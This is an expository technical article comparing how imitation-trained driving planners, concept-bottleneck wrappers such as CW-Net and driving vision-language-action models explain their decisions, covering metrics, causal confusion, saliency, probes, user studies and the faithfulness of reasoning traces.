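# Reasoning models and neuro-symbolic hybrids in autonomous driving: are their decisions more interpretable than those of imitation learning?

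## Imitation learning and what it means to interpret a driving decision

In an autonomous vehicle, the planner is the component that chooses a path based on data from cameras and other sensors. In the older, modular design, separate components detect objects, predict how they will move and plan a path around them, and the planner is mostly a set of hand-written rules. An end-to-end model replaces these components with one trained network that maps sensor data to a planned path, or directly to steering and pedal commands. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu et al., 2023) traces the idea back to ALVINN, a small neural network from 1988 that produced steering commands from camera and laser range finder data.

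Most end-to-end models learn by imitating what human or expert drivers did in recorded situations. The recordings show what the driver did but not why, and the trained network gives no reasons either. Two newer kinds of system are driving VLAs (vision-language-action models), which plan a path and also write text about the scene and the decision, and neuro-symbolic systems, which pass decisions through explicit rules. Whether the text or the rules make the decisions more interpretable depends on how an imitation-trained planner works and on which of several meanings of "interpretable" one uses.

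### Learning to drive by copying

Training starts from a large collection of recorded moments. Each one pairs an observation $o_i$ (camera images, the car's own speed) and a navigation command $c_i$ (such as "turn left at the junction") with the action $a_i$ that the expert took. The model is a function $\pi_\theta$ whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers, written together as $\theta$. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, write the objective as

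$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_i, c_i),\, a_i\big)$$

Training means finding the numbers that minimise the total difference between the model's actions and the expert's over all $N$ recorded moments. The loss $\ell$ measures the difference at a single moment; Codevilla and colleagues used the absolute difference between the two sets of controls. This plain form of imitation learning is called behaviour cloning.

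The formula has no term for a red light, a pedestrian or a collision. If the expert stopped at red lights, stopping at them lowers the loss, but so does any other rule that produces the same outputs. Most problems with imitation learning arise because the loss can't distinguish between these rules.

The action can be a set of controls or a trajectory, meaning a list of timed positions called waypoints that covers the next few seconds. A separate controller then steers the car along the waypoints. Chen and colleagues found no clear performance gap between the two choices. Trajectories are easier to compare with a recorded drive, and the usual measure for doing so is the average displacement error, or ADE. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, define it as the mean distance between matching waypoints:

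$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{p}_k - p_k \rVert_2$$

Here $\hat{p}_k$ is the $k$-th planned position, $p_k$ is where the expert's car was at that time, and $T$ is the number of waypoints.

Take a car approaching a red light at 8 metres per second, about 29 km/h. The stop line is 18 metres ahead. A pedestrian stands at the kerb, beside a crossing just past the line. The human driver in the recording has already begun to brake and comes to rest after four seconds, two metres short of the line. Two planners receive the same inputs, and each outputs one waypoint per second, all straight ahead:

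| Time | Recorded driver | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 7 m | 7 m | 6 m |
| 2 s | 12 m | 13 m | 10 m |
| 3 s | 15 m | 17 m | 12 m |
| 4 s | 16 m | 20 m | 12 m |
| ADE | | 1.75 m | 2.50 m |

Plan A misses the recorded positions by 0, 1, 2 and 4 metres, an average of 1.75. Plan B misses them by 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres, an average of 2.50. Plan A is the better imitation by ADE, but it ends two metres over the line, still moving, with the pedestrian beside it, while plan B only stops early.

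### Letting the model drive

Open-loop testing scores a plan against a recording, so the plan has no effect on the next frame. In closed-loop testing, the model drives, so each action changes what the sensors pick up next, and other road users may react. Closed-loop testing measures driving quality more faithfully, according to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a study of closed-loop evaluation, but safety concerns limit it to simulation.

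The default closed-loop benchmark is Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes through the CARLA driving simulator. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.70 for running a red light or 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that finished its route but did both at the crossing above would score 35 out of 100. NAVSIM, another widely used benchmark, falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing. The model receives one real recorded frame and outputs a single four-second plan. A short simulation then scores the plan for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. In the original version, the other road users replay their recorded movements.

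*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) compares published results across these tests. Among seven planners, UniAD had the smallest displacement error (0.73 metres) but the second-worst Bench2Drive score (37.7). Hydra-NeXt had the best score (65.9) with a larger error (0.92 metres). The rank correlation between error and score was −0.36. A negative correlation is expected, since lower error should go with better driving, but with seven planners a value that size is compatible with no relation (p = 0.43) or a moderate one. The data are therefore better evidence that ADE is unreliable than that it is worthless. NAVSIM scores tracked Bench2Drive scores much more closely, with a correlation of 0.90 over eight planners, though some planners still ranked differently on the two tests.

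Part of the gap comes from the metric. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, points out that open-loop metrics often penalise valid alternatives, as ADE does with plan B. The deeper reason is that open-loop testing only puts the model in situations that an expert driver got into. Suppose a cloned planner drifts half a metre towards the kerb. The next camera image shows a view that few recordings contain, because the expert did not drift. The model has had little training for this view, so its next error is likely to be larger, and that error moves the car somewhere even less familiar.

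This is compounding error, and the classic bound on it comes from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). If the planner makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the states the expert visits, its first mistake can come at any of the $T$ steps of a drive. At worst, that mistake leaves the car in unfamiliar states, where the planner makes a mistake at every remaining step. The expected number of mistakes can therefore grow as $T^2\epsilon$ rather than $T\epsilon$. At ten decisions per second, a one-minute drive has 600 steps. With an error rate of one in ten thousand, $T\epsilon$ is 0.06 mistakes and $T^2\epsilon$ is 36.

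That is a worst case, though Ross and colleagues note that some problems reach it. Their remedy, DAgger, lets the current model choose the actions, asks the expert for the right action in each state the model reached, adds those pairs to the training data and trains again. If the expert can recover quickly from the model's mistakes, the total grows only in proportion to $T$. The method requires an expert who is available to label the states the model reaches.

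In theory, imitation errors are a worse problem for steering, because a steering angle is continuous. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that when a smooth, deterministic policy imitates a smooth, deterministic expert, its errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die out on their own. They also find ways around this result: predicting several actions at a time, using policies with richer randomness such as diffusion models, or recording experts in a sufficiently varied range of states. Modern planners that output a trajectory already predict several actions at a time, so they may avoid the worst of these errors. It is less clear how much this helps a planner that replans at every step.

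### The right action for the wrong reason

In the red-light example, the driver has already begun to brake, and the model's input includes the car's own speed and acceleration, known as ego status. The model can reproduce the recorded trajectory either by learning to brake because the light is red or by learning to keep braking because the car is already braking. In the second case, it has mistaken a correlate of the expert's action for its cause, an error called causal confusion.

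*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) is the original paper on this effect, although Chen and colleagues find reports of it from well over a decade earlier. Its example is a camera that captures both the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images can learn to brake when the light is on. This rule fits the recordings perfectly but is useless on the road, where the light comes on only after the network brakes. If the dashboard is masked out, the same network has to learn to brake for the pedestrian in front of the car.

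The dashboard example is hypothetical, but de Haan and colleagues also cite driving results from a photorealistic video game. Of two otherwise identical models, only one received the car's past positions. That model predicted held-out expert actions better (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better), but it drove worse. It covered little more than half the distance the other model did and collided about twice as often, though the collision counts varied widely.

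Codevilla and colleagues found the same problem in CARLA and called it the inertia problem. In the recordings, a car stopped at a red light is nearly always still stopped a moment later. Their model learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, and sometimes stopped and never started again. The share of test drives that failed this way rose with the hours of training data. Adding a second training task, predicting the car's speed from the image, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

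A low ADE cannot reveal any of this. Suppose a car waits at a red light for thirty seconds, recorded at ten frames per second. The rule "if stationary, stay stationary" matches the driver in nearly all of the 300 frames and fails only around the moment the light turns green. This failure barely changes the average over a test set of similar drives, because ADE compares outputs, and the right and wrong rules produce almost the same outputs on ordinary recordings.

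In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) deleted detected objects one at a time from the internal representation of SparseDrive, an imitation-trained planner, and recorded how far the plan shifted. On average, objects that could physically matter had 9.5 times the influence of objects that could not, but in individual frames an irrelevant object sometimes shifted the plan as much as a real cause did. Suppressing the irrelevant objects changed the standard open-loop metrics by less than 0.1 metres. The team used its own geometric criteria to decide which objects were irrelevant, but the finding that displacement error barely changes does not depend on classifying every object correctly.

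Better metrics only partly solve the problem. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced the camera input of a planner trained partly by imitation with stored features from earlier drives through the same place. These features can convey the road layout, but not the current state of the light or who is at the kerb. On NAVSIM this planner scored 91.1, against 93.7 with cameras and 94.8 for the human drivers. It even stopped at some red lights, though in most of the cases they examined, the ego status already showed the car braking. On Bench2Drive, where every route begins from a standstill and the ego status provides no such clue, the score fell from 61.0 with cameras to 34.7 without. A planner that has cameras may well use them effectively, but a high NAVSIM score is weak evidence that it does.

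Besides ego status, *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists two other shortcuts that earlier work has documented: copying the expert's previous action and steering by the target point that marks the route ahead. Language may also introduce shortcuts. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), it remains unclear whether the better driving scores of models that use language come from causal reasoning or from new correlations in the text.

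### What "interpretable" can mean

A driving VLA handling the red light might write, "Stop, because the light is red and a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb." Such a text is called a reasoning trace. Calling the model interpretable because it produces this trace conflates four questions.

The explanation is clearly readable. A person can follow it and will probably find it convincing, a property that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call plausibility in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is the easiest property to obtain, since language models are best at producing fluent text.

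A grounded trace describes the scene accurately. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, require every fact that a trace uses to justify a manoeuvre to be accurate and supported by the model's visual input. The sentence above would fail if the red light governed a different lane, or if the images showed the pedestrian standing still rather than stepping into the road. Yu and colleagues also reject guesses, even correct ones, such as a claim that a vehicle ahead is slower when the images leave its relative speed unclear.

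Whether a reasoning trace produced the driving action is a question of faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Reading the trace cannot settle this because, as they point out, anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model and would not need one. Testing it requires an intervention, which changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. For example, a tester can turn the light green in the image, leave the car's speed and deceleration as they were, and see whether the model still plans to stop. A tester can also overwrite "stop" with "proceed" in the trace and see whether the trajectory follows. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and some counterexample will always turn up. Foutter and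 colleagues add that a trace can be functional, meaning that writing it improves the driving, without being faithful. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that developers commonly offer reasoning traces as a form of interpretability, yet existing driving evaluations do not directly test whether the text explains the trajectory.

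Consistency is weaker than faithfulness but easily mistaken for it. It means that the trajectory carries out the manoeuvre stated in the trace. "Stop" is consistent with plan B but not with plan A, which rolls over the line. Foutter and colleagues show that a fully faithful model must be consistent but that a consistent model need not be faithful. For example, a model that brakes only because the car is already braking could write the sentence about the red light, stop at the line and pass every test of readability, grounding and consistency. A faithful explanation can also accompany a bad decision, as when a model hallucinates a red light, brakes for it and gives the light as its reason.

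A decision is checkable if an engineer, a regulator or a separate program can establish whether it met a stated requirement without relying on the model's word. A reasoning trace can help because it contains a stated intention to compare with the trajectory, and Yu and colleagues propose using it that way. But checking doesn't require a trace. A program can test any planner's waypoints against the requirement "Do not cross the line while the light is red", provided it has an independent source for the position of the line and the colour of the light.

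A planner trained by imitation alone produces no written reasoning to compare with the scene or the trajectory. Its waypoints can still be checked from outside, like any other planner's. It also never gives a false reason. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when people act on it. Their example is a judge who trusts a model's stated grounds for predicting that a defendant will reoffend. An accident investigator reading a reasoning trace would be in much the same position.

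Robustness is a separate property from interpretability. A robust planner drives well even in conditions unlike those of training, so the car still stops when low sun washes out the traffic light or a pedestrian steps off the kerb early. An opaque planner can be robust, and good explanations don't prevent a planner from failing in fog. A link is still plausible, since a model that brakes because of the light should cope better than one that brakes out of habit when the two cues disagree. Foutter and colleagues suspect that faithful reasoning matters most in rare situations like these, where training examples are scarce. Only driving tests can settle this hypothesis, because it concerns driving performance.

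## Explaining an imitation-learned planner, and whether explanations help people

A planner trained by imitation doesn't output reasons for its decisions, but anyone who has the model can read every number the network computes between the sensor data and the waypoints. Researchers have several methods for turning these numbers into explanations people can follow, so reasoning traces have to be compared with those methods rather than with no explanation at all.

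### Maps of where the network responds

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the camera image. Depending on the method, it highlights the regions where the network is most active or those that most affect its output. Attention maps are similar, but they plot the weights inside a transformer, a type of network that combines information from different parts of the input by weighted averaging. Many planners are transformers, and *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) lists several well-known ones whose developers present attention maps as evidence of what influenced a decision.

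A bright patch on a red light shows that information about the light was present at one layer of the network. Later layers may discard that information, so the car may have braked for another reason. A planner that brakes only because it is already braking could produce the same patch.

Changing the image gives better evidence. Kim and Joe (2022), in *An XAI method for convolutional neural networks in self-driving cars*, feed a network an original image and several altered copies, then compare the values in its last hidden layer to find which parts of the image the network relies on. This is an intervention, like Guo and colleagues' deletion of detected objects from a planner's internal representation. But a street scene with a patch missing is unlike anything in the network's training data, so its response may reflect how unusual the image is.

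Mirzaie and Rosenhahn try to make the maps more informative by changing the training. The image encoder in their planner produces a stack of feature maps, coarse grids in which a high value means that the network has found some learned pattern at that place. Several maps often respond to the same place. To discourage this, they rescale each map so that its values sum to one, weight it by how active it is relative to the most active map, and add a "diversity" term to the loss:

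$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{i,j} \max_{l}\ \hat{s}^{\,l}_{ij}$$

Here $\hat{s}^{\,l}_{ij}$ is the rescaled value of map $l$ at grid position $(i,j)$. If two equally active maps both put all their weight on the traffic light, the sum is 1 and the loss is −1. If one puts all its weight on the light and the other on the pedestrian, the sum is 2 and the loss is −2. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the maps toward different positions, but the loss term doesn't specify which objects they should cover.

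They added this term to TCP, an imitation-trained planner with a single front camera, and tested both versions in CARLA. Over five runs, the mean driving score rose from 53.1 to 61.9 and route completion from 88% to 98%. Red-light violations fell from 0.04 to 0.01 per kilometre, but stop-sign violations rose from 0.09 to 0.14. They attribute this rise to the original planner often driving so slowly that it met the simulator's stopping rule by accident.

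The evidence that the new planner is more interpretable is weaker. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn drew heat maps from the last layer of the image encoder and compared them with boxes around pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. In four simulated towns, the new planner's heat maps covered 27–33% of the boxed area, against 6–9% for the original. But the share of the heat map that fell inside the boxes stayed at 1–2% for both. If coverage tripled while that share stayed the same, the highlighted area must also have grown about threefold. Overlap with the road surface also rose, from 0.02 or less to at least 0.30. The maps seem to have spread over more of the scene rather than concentrating on the relevant objects. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn reply, correctly, that the boxes fill little of the image and that good driving depends on much outside them. But this also makes coverage of the boxes a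 poor guide to what the planner relies on.

The maps also don't predict the steering very well. The correlation between total saliency and the steering signal was +0.12 for one of the planner's two output branches and +0.19 for the other, which means saliency explains 1.5% and 3.5% of the variance. The original planner's correlation for the first branch was stronger, at −0.22. The paper treats the change of sign as evidence that the network now attends to relevant cues, but a weak correlation of either sign could have many explanations.

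Mirzaie and Rosenhahn also argue that interpretability and safety go together, because the planner with better coverage committed fewer infractions. Their tuning experiment complicates this argument. They tried six weights for the diversity term, and four of them produced driving scores below the original planner's 53.1, one as low as 42.9. They give no saliency measurements for those versions. The improvement at the chosen weight looks real, since the planner also scored higher on the secret routes of the public CARLA leaderboard (70.7, against 58.6 for their reproduction of TCP). But it may come from richer features, whether or not people can interpret them.

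### Extra outputs and probes

Developers often train a planner to produce outputs besides a trajectory, such as detected objects, a map of the lanes, the state of the traffic light or the predicted motion of other cars. These auxiliary outputs are easy to read and to check against the scene. If the planner runs a red light while its traffic-light output is green, an engineer can start by investigating the detection error.

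Whether an auxiliary output influenced the decision depends on how it is connected to the planner. Usually the detector is a side branch that shares an image encoder with the planner, so it can detect a red light correctly while the planner computes its waypoints from different features. InterFuser, one of the planners that Mirzaie and Rosenhahn compare with theirs, instead calculates the car's desired speed from its predicted map of surrounding objects, so an object missing from the map can change the speed. Cost maps are also part of the decision. A planner of this type scores many possible paths and prefers the one with the lowest score, and the map displays those scores. It would show that crossing the stop line was penalized, but not whether the light or the pedestrian was the reason.

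Researchers use probes to check whether a planner holds information that it doesn't output. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to recover a fact from a network's internal values while the network stays fixed. If the probe succeeds, the network holds that fact in an accessible form. In *Interpreting the Planning and Reasoning Ability of Imitation Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues used probes to test whether an imitation-trained planner represents the future. They trained transformers on 100 to 10,000 recorded scenes, divided the possible positions into 64 cells, and had the probe predict which cell a vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later.

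The probes were right at least 40% of the time for the ego vehicle but did much worse for other vehicles, with F1 scores below 20%. F1 combines the share of reported cases that are right with the share of real cases found, and 100% is perfect. With more training scenes, the probes of other vehicles improved, and their lead over a probe given only the raw input widened. Over the same increase in training scenes, the vehicle collision rate in simulated driving on unseen scenes fell from 19% to 7%. So the planner seems to learn to anticipate other drivers to some extent just by copying what people did.

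The collision rate and the probe scores could still improve together without one causing the other. A probe shows what information is available in the planner, but the planner may not use it. Jeon and colleagues leave interventions on the internal values to future work, but they did intervene on the input. When they removed all the other vehicles from the scene, which should make driving easier, the planner had more trouble reaching its goal. It may have learned to rely on cues from the surrounding traffic, which the probes alone would not have shown.

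### Forcing a decision through named concepts

All these methods leave open whether the readable part determined the action. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (*Nature*, September 2026), Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues try to settle this by construction. The paper, a collaboration between MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, introduces the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which replaces the last layer of an existing planner.

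The planner takes a list of objects from a separate perception system, so it is not end-to-end. It learned from 80 hours of human driving by inverse reinforcement learning, a form of imitation in which the network learns to give human-like trajectories a high score. At each step it scores 146 candidate trajectories. The network encodes each candidate $\tau_i$ together with the scene as a list of numbers $\mathbf{z}_i$, which a final layer turns into a score. The car follows the highest-scoring candidate.

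CW-Net puts two small networks in place of that final layer. The first, $C$, converts $\mathbf{z}_i$ into scores for eight or ten named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", "close to cyclist" or "stop". The second, $R'$, computes the candidate's overall score from the concept scores alone:

$$r'_i = R'\big(C(\mathbf{z}_i)\big), \qquad \hat{\tau} = \tau_{\hat{i}} \ \text{ where } \ \hat{i} = \arg\max_i r'_i$$

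Since $R'$ receives nothing else, the scene can affect the choice among the candidates only through the concept scores. This is why the paper calls the explanations causally faithful.

The team froze the rest of the planner and trained $C$ and $R'$ together. They trained $C$ to reproduce labels attached to the training scenarios (500,000 in one dataset, three million in another) and $R'$ to select the same trajectory as the original planner. The wrapped planner therefore imitates a planner that was itself trained by imitation, and it copies that planner's faults. In closed-loop simulation on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded drives, it differed from the original by less than 1% on every measure.

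CW-Net was much worse at naming concepts. Averaged over the concepts, recall was 77% but precision was only 23%, meaning that when the network reported a concept, it matched the label less than a quarter of the time. F1 ranged from 0.82 for "slow" to almost zero for "close to cyclist". These results are hard to reconcile with the university's own announcement, MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, which says the training data allow CW-Net to identify concepts "accurately in a wide range of settings". Kenny and colleagues' defence is that $C$ works from the original planner's frozen features, so if those features do not separate red lights from green ones, the concept will fail for the same reason that the car does. That may often be right, but a concept can also fail because $C$ is a poor classifier, and the dashboard display looks the same in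 both cases.

The concept scores may also carry information that their names do not convey. All 146 candidates belong to the same scene, and a label like "approaching stopped vehicle" describes the scene rather than a candidate. But $R'$ must rank the candidates by differences between their concept scores, and those differences may reflect speed or curvature. Researchers who work on concept-based models call this information leakage. One of them, De Santis, told MIT News that "the model might secretly use concepts we are unaware of." The *Nature* paper reports no test for leakage. An obvious test would be to overwrite a single concept score and see whether the chosen trajectory changes as the name implies.

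### Three surprises on a test track

Kenny and colleagues put CW-Net on a real car on a private track. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel, an engineer and a researcher rode along, and a dashboard showed the concept scores as percentages. The paper describes three unplanned incidents.

In one incident, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pickup zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the display showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked cars and re-engaged self-driving, that concept's score dropped and the car set off. This supports the display's explanation, although moving the car changed more than its distance from the parked cars. The incident is also weaker evidence for CW-Net than it appears, because the car was running a variant in which the concept classifier is a side branch, placed beside the original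 final layer, and has no effect on the decision.

In another incident, the car stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The score for "approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked just before the stop, though no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place with a similar rise in the score, which ruled out the cone as the cause. The explanation was ungrounded because it misdescribed the road, but it was faithful because it correctly identified the planner's mistake.

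In the most instructive case, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but "close to cyclist" never reached 1% on the display. The driver noticed and began to engage self-driving at lower speeds. Engineers later found that nobody had configured the planner to receive cyclists as input. It was choosing trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and an emergency braking system had been stopping the car. The display gave the driver good reason for caution but did not show what was wrong.

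The cyclist case also shows a limit of the faithfulness claim. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's own account, Tomov (2026), one of the paper's senior researchers, writes, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". But in this case the car braked without any concept triggering it. CW-Net's explanations cover only the planner, which other systems in the car can overrule. Tomov acknowledges that the team used an earlier, experimental planner with notable gaps. This made surprises easier to find, and it leaves open how much CW-Net would reveal about a better planner.

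### Feeling informed and predicting the car

A driver who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" may feel better informed but be no better at predicting what the car will do. Researchers in this area study people's mental models, or their pictures of how a system works. *I Drive — You Trust* (Wiegand, Schmidmaier and colleagues, 2019), for instance, examined the mental models that experts and non-experts have of autonomous cars. Kenny and colleagues judge that earlier studies of driving explanations either relied mostly on surveys, simulators or a person pretending to be the car, or did not convincingly show that the explanations were useful in practice.

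Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) first ran an online study, reported in the preprint of the same title, in which 120 people saw a simulation of the three track incidents. The explanation came from CW-Net in half the design and was generic in the other half, and participants rated their agreement with the driver's initial, mistaken belief. Mean agreement was 3.37 with the CW-Net explanation and 5.46 with the generic one, a very large difference (Cohen's *d*, the difference between two means in standard deviations, was 1.58). The CW-Net explanations weakened the mistaken belief, but the study didn't measure whether participants could then predict what the car would do.

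The *Nature* version added a prediction task. Nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public watched replays of the incidents, chose between two reasons for the car's behaviour, and predicted what it would do if something in the scene were different. They then watched the replays again with the CW-Net display and answered the same questions. Beliefs about the car's reasons improved for eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others, and people whose beliefs improved more also tended to improve more in their predictions. However, those counts include people who kept the right answer and became more confident in it, which is close to feeling informed. No comparison group watched the replays twice without the display.

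The strongest study had one. Kenny and colleagues recruited 100 people online, of whom 99 passed the attention checks. They watched six clips of surprising behaviour and six of routine driving from public roads in Las Vegas. For 51 of them the clips came with CW-Net's concepts, while the other 48 saw speed and steering data. After each clip the screen went blank and participants answered questions about what the car was taking in (perception), why it was acting as it did (comprehension) and what it would do if circumstances changed (projection). A positive *d* favours the CW-Net group:

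| Question type | Surprising clips, *d* (95% interval) | Routine clips, *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1.29 (0.86 to 1.72) | 0.09 |
| Comprehension | 1.00 (0.58 to 1.41) | −0.51 |
| Projection | 0.61 (0.20 to 1.01) | −0.14 |

Projection matters most for a driver, but it showed the smallest of the three gains. If scores were normally distributed, a *d* of 0.61 would mean that a random person from the CW-Net group outscored a random person from the other group about two times in three. For perception, the figure would be about four in five, but some of that advantage may come from reading answers off the display.

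The paper concludes that explanations did no harm in routine driving, because none of the differences there was significant after correction for multiple tests. But the drop in comprehension (*d* = −0.51) deserves more attention. With groups of this size, its uncorrected p-value is about 0.01. It may be due to chance, but it is nearly as large as the projection gain on surprising clips. Most driving is routine, and a display with 23% precision could plausibly confuse people when nothing unusual is happening.

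For safety, a human drove the car in Las Vegas while CW-Net ran in the background. The researchers picked moments when the human's driving happened to resemble the planner's odd behaviour on the track. Participants were therefore explaining and predicting a human's driving as though it were the planner's, and the clips could not show what the planner would have done next. No one in the online studies had to act, either. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) notes that the insight has not yet been shown to come early enough for a driver to intervene reliably.

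None of these experiments measured trust, and none gave people a convincing explanation that misrepresented the planner's decision. Showing the phantom vehicle beside the cone helped people because it accurately explained the planner's decision, even though no vehicle was there. An unfaithful explanation could have the opposite effect. If the dashboard had shown "close to cyclist" while the planner ignored the cyclist, the safety driver would have had no reason to slow down, and each time the emergency brake stopped the car safely, the display would have seemed correct.

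## How a multimodal language model produces a trajectory

Unlike CW-Net, which can report only the eight or ten concepts its designers chose, a driving VLA can write any sentence about the scene. This is because its core is a multimodal language model, a network that takes in images and text and writes text. Such a model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a few digits, so developers need a way to get from tokens to waypoints.

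*EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) takes the most direct approach, in which the model writes out its waypoints as numbers. Researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo built the model on a small version of Google's Gemini.

### From camera images to written waypoints

EMMA takes in video from cameras around the car, along with a route command such as "go straight" and the car's recent motion, both written as plain text. One sample prompt gives the car's current position as 0.00, 0.00 and lists its positions over roughly the last two seconds, starting 4.09 metres back. It also lists the car's accelerations and its speeds, which rise from about 1 to 4 metres per second. EMMA must then predict the car's trajectory over the next five seconds.

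EMMA outputs 25 pairs of numbers, one for every 0.2 seconds, starting with "0.83, 0.01 and 1.72, 0.01". Each pair gives a position as the distance ahead and the distance to the side, in metres. The last position is 31.83 metres ahead. Other software converts these positions into steering and acceleration.

The probability of a whole answer $\mathbf{O}$, given the text prompt $\mathbf{T}$ and the images $\mathbf{V}$, is a product over its tokens:

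$$P(\mathbf{O}\mid\mathbf{T},\mathbf{V})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(o_i\mid o_{<i},\mathbf{T},\mathbf{V})$$

The model generates each token $o_i$ from the prompt, the images and all the previous tokens, $o_{<i}$. If it generates its reasoning before the waypoints, the reasoning is part of $o_{<i}$ for each waypoint token and can influence the waypoints.

The version of EMMA with reasoning generates text in four stages before the waypoints: a description of the scene, a list of the road users that could affect the car (with positions, such as "pedestrian at [9.01, 3.22]"), a description of what they are doing, and one of 12 driving decisions. As the car approaches the red light in the earlier example, this text might describe a junction in daylight, give the pedestrian's position, state that the pedestrian is standing at the kerb, and end with "Brake."

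### What the reasoning added

Hwang and colleagues compared versions of EMMA on an internal Waymo dataset of 24 million driving scenarios. The baseline wrote waypoints and nothing else:

| Stages of reasoning | Improvement in planning |
|---|---|
| Scene description | 0.0% |
| Critical objects | 1.5% |
| Driving decision | 3.0% |
| Objects and decision | 5.7% |
| Objects, their behaviour and decision | 6.7% |

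The scene description makes the trace easier to follow but did not improve planning. The driving decision improved planning more than any other single stage. Waymo created the training labels for this stage with a program that chose a phrase based on the recorded car's speed at the current moment, one second later and three seconds later. A car that slows down throughout gets "Brake." The label roughly summarizes the trajectory the model has to produce next, so part of the gain may come from planning coarsely before planning in detail, whether or not the model has identified a reason to brake.

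Hwang and colleagues also found that, once training had converged, it made no significant difference to EMMA's planning whether the model wrote its reasoning before or after the trajectory. Waypoints can't depend on text that comes after them, so most of the benefit probably comes from training on the reasoning rather than from generating it while driving. Hwang and colleagues conclude that when time is short, the model can write the trajectory and leave out the reasoning.

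These are open-loop results. Closed-loop testing would require realistic simulated camera images, which the team considered computationally demanding to produce. They also note that EMMA handles at most four video frames, uses no lidar or radar, and is slow for a car's onboard computer. They acknowledge that its readable outputs are usually consistent with its driving but are not guaranteed to be.

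### What changed after EMMA

In two studies, models planned worse when they wrote waypoints as text than when they used other output formats. *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai et al., 2025) trained one model to write waypoints as text and another to choose from a fixed vocabulary of short movements. The text model scored 71.3 on NAVSIM and took 7.65 seconds per plan, while the other scored 80.5 and took 3.95 seconds. *ORION* (Fu, Zhang et al., 2025) ran a similar comparison in closed-loop driving. With the same cameras and language model, text waypoints scored 42.2 on Bench2Drive, a simple decoder network scored about 70.7, and ORION's own planner scored 77.7. Both teams were promoting an alternative to text, but the gaps are large.

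Many newer designs therefore use words for the reasoning but not for the motion. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025), for example, describes a model that produces a whole stretch of trajectory in one step rather than token by token.

Reasoning is also slow. AutoVLA takes about 1.1 seconds to plan without reasoning and 10.5 seconds on average with it. At 8 metres per second, the car in the red-light example would travel 84 metres in 10.5 seconds, and the stop line is 18 metres away. Zhou and colleagues used RL post-training to reward good driving and penalise long traces, which cut the average runtime by two thirds. *AutoMoT* (2026) presents a model that runs reasoning and action at different frequencies, so the car needn't wait for a new reasoning trace before each plan.

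*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers, describes a broader move from long written traces to shortened text, predicted images and internal numerical states. Such reasoning may suit driving better, but a safety investigator can't read the numerical states. Other developers have kept written reasoning and expanded its role. *Counterfactual VLA* describes a model that drafts a sequence of manoeuvres, reasons about their possible consequences, and revises the draft before driving.

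### Four routes from text to trajectory

Write $x$ for everything the model receives, $r$ for its reasoning trace and $a$ for its trajectory. If the reasoning comes first, the model's output has the probability

$$p(r,a\mid x)=p(r\mid x)\;p(a\mid r,x)$$

The last factor contains both $r$ and $x$, so the trajectory can depend on the text and also directly on the images and the car's speed. CW-Net removes this direct dependence by giving its final scorer only the concept scores. The driving VLAs below keep it, so their architecture shows whether the text could affect the motion, but not whether it does.

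AutoVLA connects its reasoning to its trajectory most directly. Its vocabulary contains 2,048 action tokens, each representing half a second of movement as a distance forward, a distance sideways and a change of heading. Zhou and colleagues obtained them by grouping similar movements from real drives. The model writes its reasoning and then ten action tokens, which make up a five-second plan. Each action token can depend on every word before it, but also on the camera images and the car's speed, acceleration and past actions.

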